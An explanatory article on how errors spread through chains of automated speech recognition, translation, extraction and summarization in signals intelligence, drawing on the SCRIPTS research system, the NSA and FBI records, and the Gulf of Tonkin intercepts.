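# How errors spread through automated speech recognition, translation, extraction and summarization in intelligence work

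## The chain from intercepted speech to finished report

Signals intelligence is the gathering of information from other people's communications, such as telephone calls, radio traffic and written messages. For most of its history, people did the listening, translating and writing. Intelligence services now give more and more of that work to computer models, and the text one model produces can be the next model's input. A series of models may turn a recording into a paragraph that a head of government reads.

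Engineers call such a series a cascade, and each model or step in it a stage. The alternative is an end-to-end model, which turns audio into the final output without producing a written transcript in between. Every stage of a cascade discards part of what it receives. Later stages cannot recover the lost material unless someone has kept it, and they process mistakes from earlier stages like any other input.

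The chain below is a composite. Each stage appears in published research or in accounts of what agencies do, but each public description covers only part of the chain.

### One call, stage by stage

On Monday 1 June 2026, two men talk by mobile phone in a language other than English. One says, "Yusuf is bringing fifteen pumps to Karim's warehouse on Thursday, if the road is open." The call, the people and the record numbers that follow are invented. In this example, the output is correct at every stage.

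The first step, speech recognition, turns audio into written text in the same language. The audio is usually cut into stretches wherever the speaker pauses, and the output is a string of words, often without capitals or punctuation. It might be the equivalent, in the speaker's language, of "yusuf is bringing fifteen pumps to karims warehouse on thursday if the road is open". The transcript loses the tone of voice, the hesitations and any laugh that might have marked the sentence as a joke. A recognizer also scores many possible word sequences but, in the simplest arrangement, passes on only the likeliest, so the transcript doesn't show whether "fifteen" scored just above "fifty" or far above it.

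Machine translation turns that transcript into the English sample sentence printed above and does not keep the original wording. If the speaker's word for "pumps" also covers engines, or is slang for something else, the English gives one meaning and doesn't show that others were possible. From here on, a reader working only from the English cannot check the text against what the man said.

Extraction picks names, places, dates, events and relations out of the text and writes them as database fields. Its partner, entity linking, settles which known person, place or organization each name refers to. Between them they should turn the sample call into something like this:

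| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event | Delivery, planned |
| Carrier | "Yusuf" = person 114 |
| Goods | Pumps |
| Quantity | 15 |
| Destination | "Karim's warehouse" = place 31, which belongs to person 207 (Karim) |
| Date | "Thursday" = 4 June 2026 |
| Condition | Road open |
| Source | Call of 1 June 2026 |

Some of these values are not in the sentence. The software can convert "Thursday" to 4 June only because it also has the date of the recording. Matching Yusuf to the number 114 is harder. He is not on the call, so neither phone number is his, and the files may list dozens of men with that name. The linking software has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as whom Karim usually deals with. Any information that has no field in the table is lost. If there is no "condition" column, a delivery that depends on the road is recorded as unconditional.

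Extraction adds the record to the entity database, which links it to everything already filed under Yusuf, Karim and the warehouse. Analysts can then query the database for, say, all deliveries to place 31 in June or everyone within two links of Karim. The results don't include the original sentence, though the record may still point to it, and a fact from one overheard remark can appear in the same format as a fact that ten sources support.

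Summarization condenses many translated calls, sometimes along with database records, into a short text. An extractive summary copies whole sentences from its input, while an abstractive one composes new sentences. An accurate abstractive line for the sample call would be "Yusuf plans to take fifteen pumps to Karim's warehouse on 4 June, if the road is open." Summarization deliberately leaves out information, and the summary does not mention most of the day's other calls.

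Alerting compares new material with a list of interests and notifies an analyst when something matches. If the list includes place 31, the correct alert reads "Planned delivery to place 31 on 4 June, conditional on the road; see call of 1 June". Alerting is a form of triage, the automated sorting that determines which items a person will see. An item that matches nothing stays in storage, probably unread. Alerting is the last step here, but it can run much earlier, for instance as a keyword search over raw transcripts before translation.

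Finally, an analyst, with or without a model's help, writes the finished report, which gives decision-makers an assessment. A good report would state that Karim's warehouse will probably receive fifteen pumps on 4 June if the road is open, and that this judgment rests on a single intercepted call. To state the source, the analyst needs provenance, a record that links the claim to the recording and to every step in between.

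### Babel, MATERIAL and the SCRIPTS system

Much of what is publicly known about such chains comes from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the United States intelligence agencies. In 2011 it announced a programme called Babel. According to the news site The Intercept, Babel aimed to produce speech recognition that developers could quickly apply "to any human language" and that would give analysts an effective way to search masses of recorded speech. Search can tolerate more errors than reading can, so analysts may be able to use a transcript too poor to read to find the calls in which someone mentions a warehouse.

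A later IARPA programme, MATERIAL (Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language), added translation and summaries. An analyst types a query in English, and the system has to find the relevant items in a collection of foreign-language text and speech, then show enough English for the analyst to judge whether each one is worth pursuing. *System for Cross-Language Information Processing, Translation and Summarization (SCRIPTS)*, an interim report by McKeown, Hirschberg and colleagues (2021), gives the fullest description of one team's system. Columbia, Maryland, Edinburgh, Cambridge and Yale built SCRIPTS between 2017 and 2021 for nine languages: Somali, Swahili, Tagalog, Bulgarian, Lithuanian, Pashto, Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian.

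SCRIPTS transcribes speech, translates the transcripts along with written documents, and searches the results. It summarizes only the documents that the search returns. A controlling program launches the stages in a fixed order. Processing 3,000 audio files, 10,000 text files and 1,200 queries took about five days on one rented cloud server. The program saves every intermediate output to disk, and the files do not expire, so a user can go back from a summary to the translation and transcript behind it. SCRIPTS has no extraction stage, entity database or alerts.

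Speech recognition was hard in low-resource languages, which have little transcribed speech or translated text for a system to learn from. McKeown and colleagues measured recognition errors by word error rate, the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. On Kazakh broadcast-quality audio, their first system had a word error rate of 53.9%. Adding web text to the training data lowered it to 27.5%, and adding YouTube audio that the system had transcribed itself lowered it to 20.0%. At that rate, a fifteen-word sentence, the length of the sample call, contains three errors on average. A recognizer of the same general design had a word error rate of 6.9% on recorded TED talks. However, the web text helped only a little with telephone conversation, which is the kind of speech that interception mostly yields and that the team had used to train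 its first model.

Passing text from the recognizer to the translator also caused problems. A recognizer splits speech at pauses, which often do not fall at the ends of sentences, so the translator might receive two sentences run together or a fragment of a few words. To restore the sentence breaks, the team built a separate model trained on film and television subtitles. The team also supplied versions of its translators that expect lower-case text without punctuation, because recognizers produce text in that form.

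The team stored the output of three translators, two neural and one of the older statistical type. The Farsi results show why it kept more than one. On BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences match a human reference, the neural system scored 23.59 and the statistical system 16.74. When search ran over the same translations, the statistical system scored 0.386 and the neural system 0.227. McKeown and colleagues attribute this partly to the statistical system passing unknown words through untranslated. Those words distract a human reader, but a search engine can still match them.

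Those search figures come from a measure that IARPA designed to punish false alarms. The query weighted value is

1 − P(miss) − β × P(false alarm),

where P(miss) is the average share of relevant documents that the system fails to return for a query, P(false alarm) is the average share of irrelevant documents that it wrongly returns, and β is a penalty, 20 in the early phase and 40 later. A perfect system scores 1, and one that returns nothing scores 0. Early SCRIPTS submissions scored about 0.30 for Swahili and 0.19 for Somali. To see what that means, suppose that a system misses six in ten relevant documents and wrongly returns one irrelevant document in every two hundred. With β at 20 it scores 1 − 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.30. (The 0.386 and 0.227 for Farsi are the values at the best possible cutoff, so they flatter both systems somewhat.) In such a chain the commonest fate of a relevant call may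 well be that no summary of it ever exists.

In Kazakh, searching a lattice instead of only the recognizer's single best guess raised mean average precision from 0.630 to 0.662. A lattice is a compact graph of many alternative transcripts, with a probability on each branch. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top.

The system built extractive summaries by choosing translated sentences that resembled the query and highlighting the matching words. Early on, the judges, many of them crowd workers hired online, often rejected a relevant summary if the exact query words were missing or not highlighted. For its last group of languages, the team trained a translation model that takes an English query word along with the foreign sentence and is biased towards using that word. SCRIPTS used this model to retranslate documents it had already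 rated as very probably relevant, and the judges accepted more summaries.

The last step, in which the search query steers the translation, deserves more suspicion than the others. Suppose an analyst searches for "pumps", and the speaker's word could mean pumps or engines. The translator will then tend to write "pumps", and the analyst will read a sentence that seems to confirm the search, partly because the search shaped it. McKeown and colleagues were solving a real problem, since a search for "pumps" should not fail because the translator preferred a synonym, and they also wanted summaries to show when documents were irrelevant. But acceptance by a reader is a weaker test than accuracy, especially when the reader does not know the original language.

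All of this evidence comes from laboratory tests. IARPA paid for the work and set the task, but the systems ran on test collections and the judges were not intelligence analysts. SCRIPTS is a good guide to how the stages fit together, but only a rough guide to how well an operational system performs.

### What is public about the NSA and the CIA

The best evidence on operational systems is a set of internal documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. They show that the NSA was processing speech by machine well before the current generation of models. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006), an item in an internal NSA newsletter, describes a programme meant to use language technology to alert analysts about targets in real time. It also describes VoiceRT, a tool for searching voice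 recordings by keyword, whose 2004 prototype was called RHINEHART.

*RHINEHART, VoiceRT, how NSA converted spoken words into text*, a trade-press account of the same leak in Security Affairs, reports that RHINEHART could automatically compare incoming calls with set lists of words, or let analysts search repeatedly through months of stored traffic. VoiceRT, which by this account appeared in Baghdad in 2009, was meant to index and tag a million cuts of audio a day. That is a design figure from an internal document, and it refers to indexing for keyword search, which is much less work than the full processing that took SCRIPTS five days for 3,000 files. A successor called SPIRITFIRE followed in 2011 and 2012 and provided transcripts of both sides of a conversation.

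In 2015, The Intercept reported that the NSA made widespread use of speech-to-text, with results that were imperfect but good enough to make far more conversation searchable. According to a Democracy Now! interview with the reporter, Dan Froomkin, the technology was used mostly in Iraq, Afghanistan and Mexico. The interview left open how far it was used on the calls of American citizens. *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text*, the Benton Institute's digest of the reporting, says the agency had been limited to a tiny percentage of the traffic because people had to do the listening.

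Newer claims are less well documented. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the NSA's language technology identifies speakers and translates in more than 90 languages, so analysts can sort millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the relevant ones. The article gives no source for the figure. The claim is consistent with the trend in the older documents, but it includes no information about quality in any of those languages, and the SCRIPTS results suggest that quality would vary widely among them.

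The chain ends with the finished report, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has reportedly used AI at that stage. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke on 9 April 2026 at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy group. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Eight days later, Semafor made a stronger claim in its headline, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). SCSP's own account, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls the report "AI-assisted".

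The difference between these claims matters because an analyst who checked the text against the sources could have caught mistakes from earlier stages, a chance that was missing if no person took part. Ellis's plans for the wider workforce sound closer to the cautious version. Defense One quotes him promising that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help them draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. However, he was describing future tools, not the report in question. None of the three accounts gives the report's subject or sources, so it is unclear whether it drew on intercepted speech, or whether it was a finished assessment or something closer to raw reporting.

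Most of what an outsider would need to judge such a chain is secret. Asked in 2015 about the limits on speech-to-text, Robert Litt, the intelligence community's chief lawyer, told reporters: "I am not acknowledging that these techniques exist even." Even GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, complained in a 2009 assessment cited by The Intercept that the results of American government evaluations of speech recognition were not public, which made comparison difficult. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the campaign group Privacy International draws on leaked documents, procurement requests and guarded official statements to conclude that agencies' AI can "likely" map relationships and identify targets. Those abilities would require something like the extraction and database stages above, but the conclusion is an inference, and nobody has described the systems involved.

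There is public evidence about each stage, but little about how output passes from one stage to the next. It is not publicly known which agencies let a translation enter a database without a person reading it, or whether a recognizer's uncertainty about "fifteen" is recorded anywhere after the transcript. The agencies publish no error rates for real intercepted calls, so any estimate of how often the sample call would come through intact has to start from research systems like SCRIPTS and from civilian systems. Those systems worked on different recordings, and no one was trying to deceive them.

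## Backlogs and mistranslations when people did the work

How good a chain of models has to be depends partly on how well people did the same work before. Some recordings reached linguists days late or never, and linguists mistranslated others that reached them within minutes. The delays are better documented than the mistranslations, because auditors can count the hours of recordings nobody has heard, whereas a wrong translation usually goes unnoticed until somebody has a reason to check it.

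### Two messages from 10 September 2001

On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two short messages in Arabic. Its linguists translated them on 12 September, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. The messages became public in June 2002, during a joint House and Senate inquiry into the attacks. Pincus and Priest, in *NSA Sent a Warning on Eve of 9/11*, gave the English as "The match is about to begin" and "Tomorrow is zero hour". CNN (2002), citing two congressional sources, gave it as "the match begins tomorrow" and "Tomorrow is zero day". The first difference matters a little, because only CNN's version says when the match begins. The NSA's linguists may have been unsure of the Arabic, or the officials who talked to reporters may have remembered the messages differently.

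According to Buncombe (2002), in *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September*, the messages were between al-Qaeda associates in Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia, and the NSA had rated them "high priority" but not "top priority". They presumably waited behind other material.

The two-day delay is well established, but the evidence is too thin to show that translating the messages sooner would have given a warning of the attacks. CBS News reported that the messages gave no time, place or type of event, and that the intelligence agencies weren't sure they referred to the attacks at all. Officials told CNN that they did not consider the messages actionable. An analyst who read them on the 10th would have learned that something was starting the next day, but would not have had the hindsight that now makes the two sentences stand out from everything else in the queue.

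### The FBI's unheard recordings

The best public count of unheard recordings is for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), whose linguists review wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), a report by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, totals the audio that the FBI collected from October 2001 to December 2003 and had not reviewed.

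| Languages mainly used in | Hours collected | Hours not reviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterterrorism | 617,331 | 123,638 | 20% |
| Counterintelligence | 974,694 | 370,840 | 38% |
| Other such cases | 83,243 | 5,133 | 6% |
| All | 1,675,268 | 499,611 | 30% |

The hours are the FBI's own figures, which the auditors did not verify. Field offices compiled them by hand every quarter, which took busy offices about a week, and the FBI and the auditors agreed that the totals were imprecise. Some of the audio was in English and needed no translation. To review a recording, a linguist listened, decided whether anything mattered, and passed on what did, so one person did the recognition, the translation and the triage. A call that the linguist wrongly judged to be small talk still counted as "reviewed".

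The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General explains in a footnote that the FBI based its staffing plans on one full-time linguist getting through 1,000 hours of audio or 50,000 pages of text a year. At that rate, the unheard half-million hours would have kept 500 linguists busy for a year. The FBI was short of linguists. Vetting eliminated more than 90% of applicants, and those who passed waited about 13 months. The FBI hired 626 linguists between September 2001 and April 2004, but departures cut the net gain to 331.

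The number of linguists explains only part of the backlog, though. In the 2003 fiscal year the Bureau collected about 720,000 hours of audio and 2.1 million pages of text in its main counterterrorism and counterintelligence languages. By its planning standard, that was enough work for roughly 760 full-time linguists. The Bureau had 883 linguists in 2001 and 1,214 by April 2004, but about two-thirds of them were contractors, who averaged 29 hours a week on these cases. Field offices also borrowed linguists for criminal wiretaps, sometimes for months, and linguists hired for Korean could not translate the backlog in Pashto.

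The recording software made things worse. The systems had little storage and automatically deleted old sessions to make room for new ones, sometimes before anyone had listened to them. In three of the eight offices that the auditors tested, al-Qaeda recordings may have disappeared from the active system this way. Copies survived on archive disks, but the disks did not show which sessions a linguist had already heard, and staff had no way of knowing that they should ask for the copies. FBI policy required linguists to review al-Qaeda audio within 12 hours of interception. In April 2004, 36% of the al-Qaeda sessions that field offices forwarded to the translation centre at headquarters took longer than that to arrive.

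The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General noted in *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) that the quarterly survey did not report backlog as such or separate terrorism cases from espionage cases. The FBI's *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005) quoted a more favorable finding from the auditors, that none of the counterterrorism audio backlog in March 2005 was in the highest-priority cases.

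In 2009 another Inspector General report found that linguists had read every page of text collected between 2006 and 2008 but had not listened to 1.2 million of 4.8 million hours of audio, according to a summary by Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website. That is 25%, the same share that Talking Points Memo's *IG Report* gives for terrorism and espionage cases since 2003 and criminal cases since 2005. About 1.1 million of the unheard hours concerned counterintelligence and only 47,000 counterterrorism, so the Bureau had evidently put its linguists where it thought the danger was. The Bureau disputed the 47,000 figure, according to NBC News' *FBI faces counterterror backlog*, saying that the auditors had counted recordings twice when offices shared them and that the true figure was 4,770.

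None of these figures measures accuracy. They don't show how many of the reviewed hours a linguist understood correctly.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

The best-documented case of error is much older. On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox, which was collecting signals off their coast. American intercept stations had picked up signs of the attack beforehand. Two days later the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to bomb North Vietnam's naval bases. Congress then passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave Johnson a legal justification for a much larger war.

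The second Gulf of Tonkin attack did not happen. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, an NSA history by Robert Hanyok first published in a classified journal in 2001, reconstructed the night from 122 signals intelligence products. The official version had used fifteen. The agency released the study in 2005, after senior officials had resisted because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq, according to History News Network.

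On 3 August, analysts at Phu Bai, an intercept site in South Vietnam, had already made what would be called an entity-linking error in a modern automated chain. They took "135", the number of a torpedo boat squadron, for the name of a single boat, and reported a threatening concentration of vessels when the North Vietnamese were searching for their damaged boats.

At 18:15 local time on 4 August, the Marine unit at Phu Bai sent a Critic, the most urgent class of message, warning of possible naval operations against the destroyers that night. A follow-up named three boats. The intercepted order named boats but gave no target, and the Marines had caught only its first part. It told the crews to prepare for *hanh quan*, a phrase that usually means military operations but can also mean a long march or movement, or a voyage in the case of a boat. The voyage was to salvage the boats damaged on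 2 August, and a tug was on its way to tow them home.

The American navy's intercept station at San Miguel, in the Philippines, translated the same order as an instruction about refuelling. Its analysts titled their report "Replenishment of DRV naval vessel" (the DRV was North Vietnam). This translation was better, but because it described something routine, they sent it two levels of urgency below the Critic, and it came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

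Captain John Herrick, the commander aboard the Maddox, did not know that the attack was only Phu Bai's interpretation. He told his superiors he had information that torpedo boats were about to attack. Both ships then picked up flickering radar contacts, and from 21:40 they fired at them for about two hours. Sonar operators reported more than two dozen torpedoes, but most or all of these were noise from the ships' own violent turns. Pilots overhead saw no boats. Within an hour of the last shots, Herrick reported that the action left "many doubts".

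Just as the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai undercut its own warning by reporting that the damaged boats, including one it had named as an attacker, were waiting for a tow. Analysts at NSA headquarters did not withdraw the Critic. In a situation report, they suggested that boats from another base, Quang Khe, had carried out the attack. The boats at Quang Khe carried no torpedoes and could not have covered the distance in time.

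A translation from NSA headquarters, which looked like a North Vietnamese account of the battle, then seemed to settle the matter. It differed from what San Miguel had first reported, as did two items in the summaries that the agency issued over the next two days.

| What San Miguel reported | What NSA headquarters issued |
|---|---|
| "We shot at" two planes and damaged at least one | We shot down two planes and damaged another |
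| "We sacrificed two comrades" | "We sacrificed two ships" |
| "When ((you)) meet the enemy T333 must mobilize" | "Khoai had met the enemy" |
| Two single-propeller planes approaching a merchant ship | Two bombers, apparently shadowing the destroyers |

The first two rows come from the supposed battle account, which Hanyok shows was two separate messages that analysts had joined. The second message had its own North Vietnamese file number. The first probably concerned the fighting of 2 August, which fits both the claims about aircraft and the casualties on one of the torpedo boats. The second described that evening, when people on the coast or in nearby boats apparently mistook American flares or star shells for aircraft falling into the sea.

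The dating was wrong as well. A North Vietnamese operator had logged the first message at 22:42, barely an hour after the shooting began. Somebody had to write it and encipher it by hand before that, and Haiphong had probably relayed it from another station, so its author must have written it around when the destroyers opened fire, or earlier. The analysts who issued the translation did not point out these times. They connected the message to the battle because they had intercepted it during the battle. A linguist who was there remembered the question as "Was this, or was this not?", and Hanyok calls the answer a coin toss. Software makes the same inference in the sample call when it uses the date of the recording to turn "Thursday" into 4 June, which works for a plan but fails for a report of something that happened two days earlier.

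In the third row, the translation turned a conditional order about a future meeting with the enemy into a statement about a past event. Khoai was probably the squadron's commander. The intercept came from the early hours of 5 August, after the supposed battle was over.

### What reached the White House

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff met late that afternoon, Washington time, to decide whether the attack had happened. They relied on five points: a searchlight, cockpit lights, a boat numbered 142 that had fired at two aircraft, the loss of two North Vietnamese boats, and the judgment of the admiral commanding in the Pacific. The points about boat 142 and the two lost boats came from the same translation. The number 142 was also doubtful, because San Miguel had probably swapped the sender and receiver of the message.

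By Hanyok's timeline, Johnson had approved the air strikes about half an hour before the NSA issued the translation, so the translation did not cause them on its own. But he wanted confirmation, and Herrick's doubts were arriving at the same time. Those doubts applied to all the evidence except the intercepts, and officials explained away whatever contradicted them. When nobody could find a lost American aircraft, officials supposed that the North Vietnamese had mistaken flares for falling planes.

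NSA summaries then used one error as evidence for another. The first said that a North Vietnamese message had "confirmed" the destroyers' claim to have sunk two boats, although the message referred to two men, not two boats. The third said that the intercepts "demonstrate irrefutably" a planned attack. Summaries of this type were supposed to carry notes naming the reports behind them, but these had none. Hanyok needed extensive research to trace the fragments, and he never found the source of one of them.

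In October 1964 the NSA compiled a chronology that used six of the 59 signals products relevant to 4 August and left out the salvage reports. The NSA used this chronology to answer Senate inquiries in 1968 and 1975. The original Vietnamese text of the battle account is missing, and so is a San Miguel translation that might have settled whether the word was "comrades" or "boats".

The NSA has contested part of this history. In its *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), its policy director, Louis Giles, accepted that there had been no attack and found it convincing that analysts had merged two reports, but he denied that anyone had misled the administration. He wrote that the chronology was for internal use and that the NSA had sent its reports to many customers. Its doubt about "comrades" had reached the president, since Johnson recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him the phrase could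 mean two boats or two men. Giles also defended Phu Bai, arguing that after a real attack on 2 August, most commanders would rather have a false warning than none.

The last argument is a good one and would justify the Critic even if the reading was poor, but it doesn't justify leaving the warning uncorrected after better information arrived. The argument about Johnson is weaker than it looks, because although he may have heard about the ambiguity, the written summaries still contained the phrase "two ships".

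Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, answered that the missing papers were numbered reports of a kind the agency kept, not raw traffic that it routinely destroyed. He also cited a 1967 memorandum in which the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that the original intercepts were still in storage.

The two men disagree most about motive. Hanyok thinks the first mistakes were honest, but that people who believed the attack had happened later selected evidence deliberately and explained away whatever didn't fit. In both accounts, the same errors pass through the same people. Nobody had to plant false information, as the Americans did in 1942 with a message about Midway's water supply, or invent it, as the Iraqi informant known as Curveball did before the 2003 war.

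### Mokusatsu

Japan's reply to the Potsdam Declaration is a more famous case of mistranslation, but a much weaker one. On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces. The Japanese cabinet decided to wait, partly because it hoped the Soviet Union would mediate. On 28 July Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. The word, written with the characters for "silence" and "kill", can mean to ignore something or to treat it with silent contempt, and some have argued that it can also mean to withhold comment. Japan's own news agency used "ignore" in its English-language version, and the Allied press reported a rejection. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

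The scholar Kazuo Kawai argued in 1950 that Suzuki had meant only to put off an answer, and popular writers turned this into the claim that one mistranslated word had led to the atomic bombings. In 1968, an article in an internal NSA journal used the story to teach translators to tell the reader when a word has two meanings.

The story holds up as a lesson for translators, but it has several problems as an explanation of Hiroshima. By most accounts Suzuki went on to say that Japan would fight to the end, which makes the mild reading unlikely. The written order to use the bomb is dated 25 July, a day before the declaration and three days before he spoke. President Harry Truman later wrote that the order was to stand unless Japan sent an acceptable reply, and "no comment" would not have been one. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic cables, in which the foreign minister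 refused unconditional surrender, so Washington did not depend on the press for its view of Tokyo. If the world had misunderstood Suzuki, his government had more than a week before the bombing to correct the mistake and did not.

A softer translation would have made it harder to say publicly that Japan had refused. It might have helped officials who wanted to wait, though there is little sign that they would have won the argument. The original wording was ambiguous, but the claim that this ambiguity decided anything is weak.

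### What faster processing would have changed

The backlogs are a strong argument for automation. Software that processed messages as they arrived would have put the two Arabic messages into rough English on 10 September, and it would have given the FBI a transcript, however poor, that agents could search for each of its 499,611 hours of unheard audio. Hiring could not have done this, because each recruit took more than a year to clear. But automation would not have guaranteed that anyone read the output, and the deleted al-Qaeda recordings show that software can also lose material.

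The Tonkin case is much less encouraging. A sensible translation of the refuelling order existed that same night, and the Americans had the intercepts about the salvage. Trained linguists and analysts chose one sense of an ambiguous phrase, dated an event by when the message about it was intercepted, merged two messages and quoted the result in summaries without sources, and they did most of this in under a day. Models can make each of these mistakes faster. Speed would have helped with the rest of the record, because the NSA did not ask its field stations for all of their intercepts until 7 August, two days after the bombing.

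## How errors add up, cancel or grow from stage to stage

Most of the officials who used the Tonkin intercepts worked from text that somebody else had already interpreted. Every stage of a cascade after the first likewise works from an earlier stage's interpretation. A mistake can have four outcomes, depending on the stage that receives it.

A stage absorbs an error when it produces the same output as it would have from correct input. In an audiobook example from *Consecutive Decoding for Speech-to-text Translation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the system transcribed "today" as "to day" but still produced a perfect French translation.

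A stage passes an error on when its output contains the same mistake and no new ones. A translator that receives the word for "fifty" writes "fifty", even if the speaker said a different number.

A stage amplifies an error when its output is wrong in more places than its input, or in a more important place. If a recognizer drops the word "not" from a film review, software that sorts reviews into favorable and unfavorable may misclassify it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared two systems on a sorting task of this kind and found a damaged transcript behind 66% of the mistakes that both made.

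Finally, a stage can turn an error into a different kind of error. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) describes a spoken question in Telugu, a language of southern India, that meant "What causes ringworm?" The recognizer garbled the word for ringworm, and the transcript meant something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?" A language model given this transcript answered "heat" instead of the correct answer, "fungus". A reader of the transcript would have suspected a mistake, but the answer looks normal.

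To find out which of the four has happened, researchers can run a stage twice, once on the faulty input and once on a corrected version, and compare the results. Most of the studies below do something like this.

### Two mistakes in the sample call

Suppose "fifteen" and "fifty" sound as alike in the speaker's language as they do in English, and the recognizer picks the wrong one. Suppose also that the man pauses before adding "if the road is open". The recognizer cuts the audio at the pause and writes nothing for the short, quiet piece that follows.

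| Stage | "Fifty" for "fifteen" | No "if the road is open" |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | One wrong word | Five missing words |
| Translation | "fifty pumps" (passed on) | A complete English sentence that states a firm plan (different kind of error) |
| Extraction | Quantity: 50 (passed on) | Condition: empty (passed on) |
| Summary | "Yusuf plans to take fifty pumps..." (passed on) | "...to Karim's warehouse on 4 June" (passed on) |
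| Alert | "Planned delivery to place 31" (absorbed) | "...on 4 June; see call of 1 June" (passed on) |

The wrong number doesn't appear in the alert because the alert gives no quantity, but the database still holds the 50. A small change to the alerting rule could make this stage amplify the error instead. If analysts had asked to hear only about deliveries of more than forty items, the correct transcript would have produced no alert and the faulty one an urgent alert.

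The lost condition is harder to notice. "Yusuf is bringing fifty pumps to Karim's warehouse on Thursday" is an accurate translation of the transcript, and a reviewer who compared the two would approve it. If rain closes the road and no pumps arrive, an analyst who never saw the five missing words might wrongly infer that Yusuf had changed his plans, or even that he knew someone was listening.

### Four stages at 95%

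The usual way to estimate the reliability of a chain is to multiply. If each of four stages handles 95% of items correctly, and a failure at one stage makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chain handles

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

of them correctly. Nearly one call in five would reach the end with an error in it. With eight stages the figure would be 66%.

This calculation assumes that every error carries through to the final output and that the stages fail independently. If four stages each process 1,000 calls at 95% accuracy, each fails on 50, for 200 failures in all. If those failures all fall on different calls, the chain is right 80% of the time. If all four stages fail on the same 50 calls, it is right 95% of the time. The standard formula gives 81%, close to the bottom of that range.

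In *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (1994), Rayner, Carter and colleagues measured where errors arose in a system that translated spoken English questions about air travel into Swedish, with a vocabulary of about 1,500 words. They divided the process into four steps: recognizing the words, analyzing the sentence, analyzing it again with a smaller and faster grammar, and producing the Swedish. They ran 1,001 new utterances through the system. Whenever an early step failed in a way they could fix, they supplied the correct result and restarted the system from that point.

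If the steps had failed independently, a corrected utterance would have done as well afterwards as one that had never gone wrong. It did much worse at every step:

| Step | Success when nothing had gone wrong before | Success after an earlier error that the team had corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence analysis | 89.5% | 63.7% |
| Analysis with the smaller grammar | 92.5% | 74.8% |
| Producing the Swedish | 82.5% | 63.3% |

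The right-hand column does not measure damage from bad input, because the input was by then correct. It shows that the utterances the recognizer got wrong were also harder to analyze and translate. Multiplying the four separate success rates together predicted that the system would fail on 53.5% of utterances, but it failed on 46.2%. (The true rate was probably lower still. The judges counted a recognition as wrong if it had "a" where the speaker said "the", and the tally treated every such utterance as a failure of the whole system.)

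Sentence length does not seem to explain why the formula overestimated failures, although long sentences are hard for every step. When Rayner and colleagues kept only utterances of ten words or fewer, the overestimate rose slightly, from 16% to 19%. They thought it more likely that all the steps had learned from similar material, so that every step handled sentences with common words in a common order well and unusual sentences badly.

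The system is more than thirty years old and its methods have largely gone out of use, so its exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. The explanation probably still applies, since recognizers and translators still learn mostly from the kinds of speech and text that are plentiful. The better average hides the fact that calls are more likely to fail when the speaker has an unusual dialect, the line is poor or the subject is odd, and some of those calls will come from the speakers an intelligence service most wants to understand.

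### What each added stage costs

Before recognition, software often has to find where each utterance starts and stops and identify its language, and these steps are easily overlooked as sources of error. In *Project MOSLA*, Hagiwara and Tanner (2024) measured how they affected recognition in recordings of online language lessons, where teachers and learners switched between English and either Arabic, Spanish or Chinese. They scored recognition by character error rate, which is like word error rate but counts single characters, and scored the software that splits the audio out of 100, with higher scores better.

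| Language taught | Score of the cutting software | Character error rate with cuts and language labels made by people | Character error rate with every step automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 79.6 | 23% | 34% |
| Spanish | 69.4 | 27% | 33% |
| Chinese | 86.1 | 16% | 31% |

Both columns use the same recognizer. Its error rate on Chinese nearly doubled, mostly because of how the software cut the audio rather than wrong language labels. The software cut the Chinese lessons best and the Spanish lessons worst, yet recognition suffered most on Chinese and least on Spanish. A stage's own score was therefore a poor guide to how much its errors affected the next stage, at least in this small comparison of three languages.

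*VākQA* tests a later stage, question answering. Akkiraju and colleagues collected 2,001 spoken questions from Telugu quiz videos. Software transcribed the videos and picked out the questions and answers, then five people checked the results against the audio and translated them into English by hand. The team put the questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, in several forms. They then used Gemini to mark the answers from 1 to 5. Its marks followed those of five human raters more closely than any other automatic method's did, though they were slightly stricter.

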